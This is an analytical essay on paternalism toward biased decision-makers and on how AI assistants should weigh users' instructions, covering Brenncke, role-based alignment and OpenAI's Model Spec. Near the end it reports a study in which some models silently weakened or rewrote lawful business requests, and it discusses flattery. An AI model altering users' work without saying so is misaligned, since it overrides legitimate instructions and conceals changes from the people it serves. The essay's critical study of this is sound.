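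A second possible reply is that people do make reflective judgements. If Ana asks on Friday for a rule that binds her on Sunday, nobody has to reconstruct her judgement. Even so, that judgement depends on her circumstances, as the workers' orders did, and an official who gives it priority is choosing to listen to Ana on Friday over Ana on Sunday. Most people would probably support that choice, but the official could still override Ana when she had changed her mind for a good reason.

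### Rules of thumb that suit their surroundings

Some researchers object instead that much of what economists call bias works well in practice. Brenncke (2023), in *Reconceptualizing Behaviorally Informed Consumer Law and Policy*, points out that a bias is always a departure from some standard. Most legal scholars use rational choice theory as the standard, often without saying so. Brenncke argues that this standard is wrong when people can't know the probabilities or when the best choice is too hard to compute, and that both conditions are common for real consumers.

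One alternative is ecological rationality, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it works where people use it. Suppose someone always files a form on the first day, however much effort it takes. By the standard theory, this is an error because it ignores the option value of waiting. The table compares this rule's average payoff with what each person gets by deciding day by day.

| Person | Deciding day by day | Always filing on Saturday |
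|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Ben | 4.48 | 1.88 |
| Cara | 4.99 | 5.13 |

Cara does slightly better by ignoring the option to wait than by weighing it, because she weighs it badly. If an official taught her about option value without curing her present bias, she might end up worse off. Ignoring the option would do Ben serious harm. Whether ignoring it counts as a bias therefore depends on the costs a person faces, which the office can't see.

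A critic could reply that the settings in which people choose change, and that firms often design them. Comparing loans by their first monthly payment is a sensible shortcut if the payments never change. Once lenders offer low introductory rates, the same shortcut leads people to the loan with the highest later payments. A regulator who trusts people's shortcuts too much could leave them exposed to any firm that learns to exploit those shortcuts.

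Brenncke gives more space to exploitation by firms than to any other topic. He argues that the law should intervene because consumers are harmed, not because they are biased, and that it should start from the shortcuts people use and what firms do with them. A regulator who took this approach would not have to decide whether a shortcut is irrational, but she would still have to decide what counts as harm. If she counted every repossessed home, she would count Marta's even if Marta had chosen well and lost it only because her employer shut down. Brenncke also considers autonomy as a standard, under which officials would ask whether a choice was really the person's own. That may suit cases of manipulation, but it brings back the question of which of Ana's views is hers.

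### Assistants with a job to do

An AI assistant faces the tax office's problem many times a day, with much more information about each person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should stop trying to match an assistant's behaviour to each user's preferences. They doubt that programmers can list every important bias, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as an obstacle to learning biases from behaviour. They also think people construct preferences from their values and reasons as they go along, so a single reward function would be the wrong target even if a machine could infer it.

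"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. The paper would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other on one scale.

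Nobody can tell from Marta's and Colin's mortgage applications what each would want on reflection, but people might agree that a good mortgage adviser checks whether a client could make the higher payments without refinancing. A mortgage assistant that follows this standard asks both about their income. Marta answers easily, and Colin finds out that his plan depends on house prices. The assistant has helped him without forming any theory of his biases.

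This works because people already agree fairly well about what advisers should do. Where they disagree, the negotiators have to make the same normative assumptions as anyone else. For example, they have to decide whether a diet assistant should mention the calories in a birthday cake, when some users will welcome the reminder and others will resent it. Role-based standards risk both errors in such cases, because one standard applies to people who need different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that an agreed standard is at least public, so users know what to expect and can argue for a change, whereas they can do neither when an assistant relies on a guess about their hidden preferences.

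OpenAI has chosen a rule that gives more weight to what users say. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. But OpenAI says instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

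Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on users' mistakes, which describes two errors. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful in situations the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might react to relevant information or a chance to think. If a man is about to send an angry email he may regret, the model can tell him that, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

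This is close to Schwartz's position, which combines a presumption of rationality with warnings that burden people little, and the formula for average welfare gives it some support. Suppose a warning irritates a user who means every word of his email, lowering his welfare by 1, but raises by 20 the welfare of a user who would regret sending it. The warning is worthwhile if more than one in 21 such users would regret the email. Refusing to send the email would also raise the second user's welfare by 20 but would lower the first user's by 20, so it is worthwhile only if more than half would regret the email. An assistant usually has good reason to think that the share is above 5% and seldom has good reason to think it is above 50%.

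The revised Spec handles flattery similarly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The woman who wants to open a café gets a frank answer unless she asks for encouragement. She can ask for it in one extra sentence, but if the model flattered her and she mistook that for advice, she would not know to ask for anything different.

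The rule's main risk is that it leaves biased people's mistakes uncorrected. An instruction is itself a choice, so bias can affect it too. A warning helps someone who has overlooked something, but Felix may know that he would rather have cooked and still order the takeaway. Obeying can also weaken people's judgement if they ask to have decisions made for them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that the potential for AI to undermine users' judgement appeared to be increasing.

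Mowshowitz broadly approves of the Spec but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about the hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Some current models make the opposite error. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks each, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the user's request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The two Claude models did it most in legal work, at 70.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, the model admitted about three-quarters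 of the time that it had substituted its own judgement.

These figures do not show whether the changes made the documents better or worse for the users. Some instructions could have been mistakes that a good lawyer would have queried, but the lawyer would then have let the client decide. When a model rewrites a clause without telling the client, it makes that decision for her, and she may sign terms she never agreed to if she does not notice the change. Flagging the changes would also have produced evidence that could correct the model, because the users' replies would have shown which changes they wanted.

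An assistant can't simply follow instructions when a person gives two that conflict. Suppose Felix tells his assistant at lunchtime to refuse any takeaway order that evening, then at seven o'clock tells it to order one. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, it can't help him keep to a plan he later tries to break. If it holds him to the earlier one, it might leave him hungry when his cooker has broken. The assistant could reduce that risk by asking him at lunchtime which exceptions he wants to allow.
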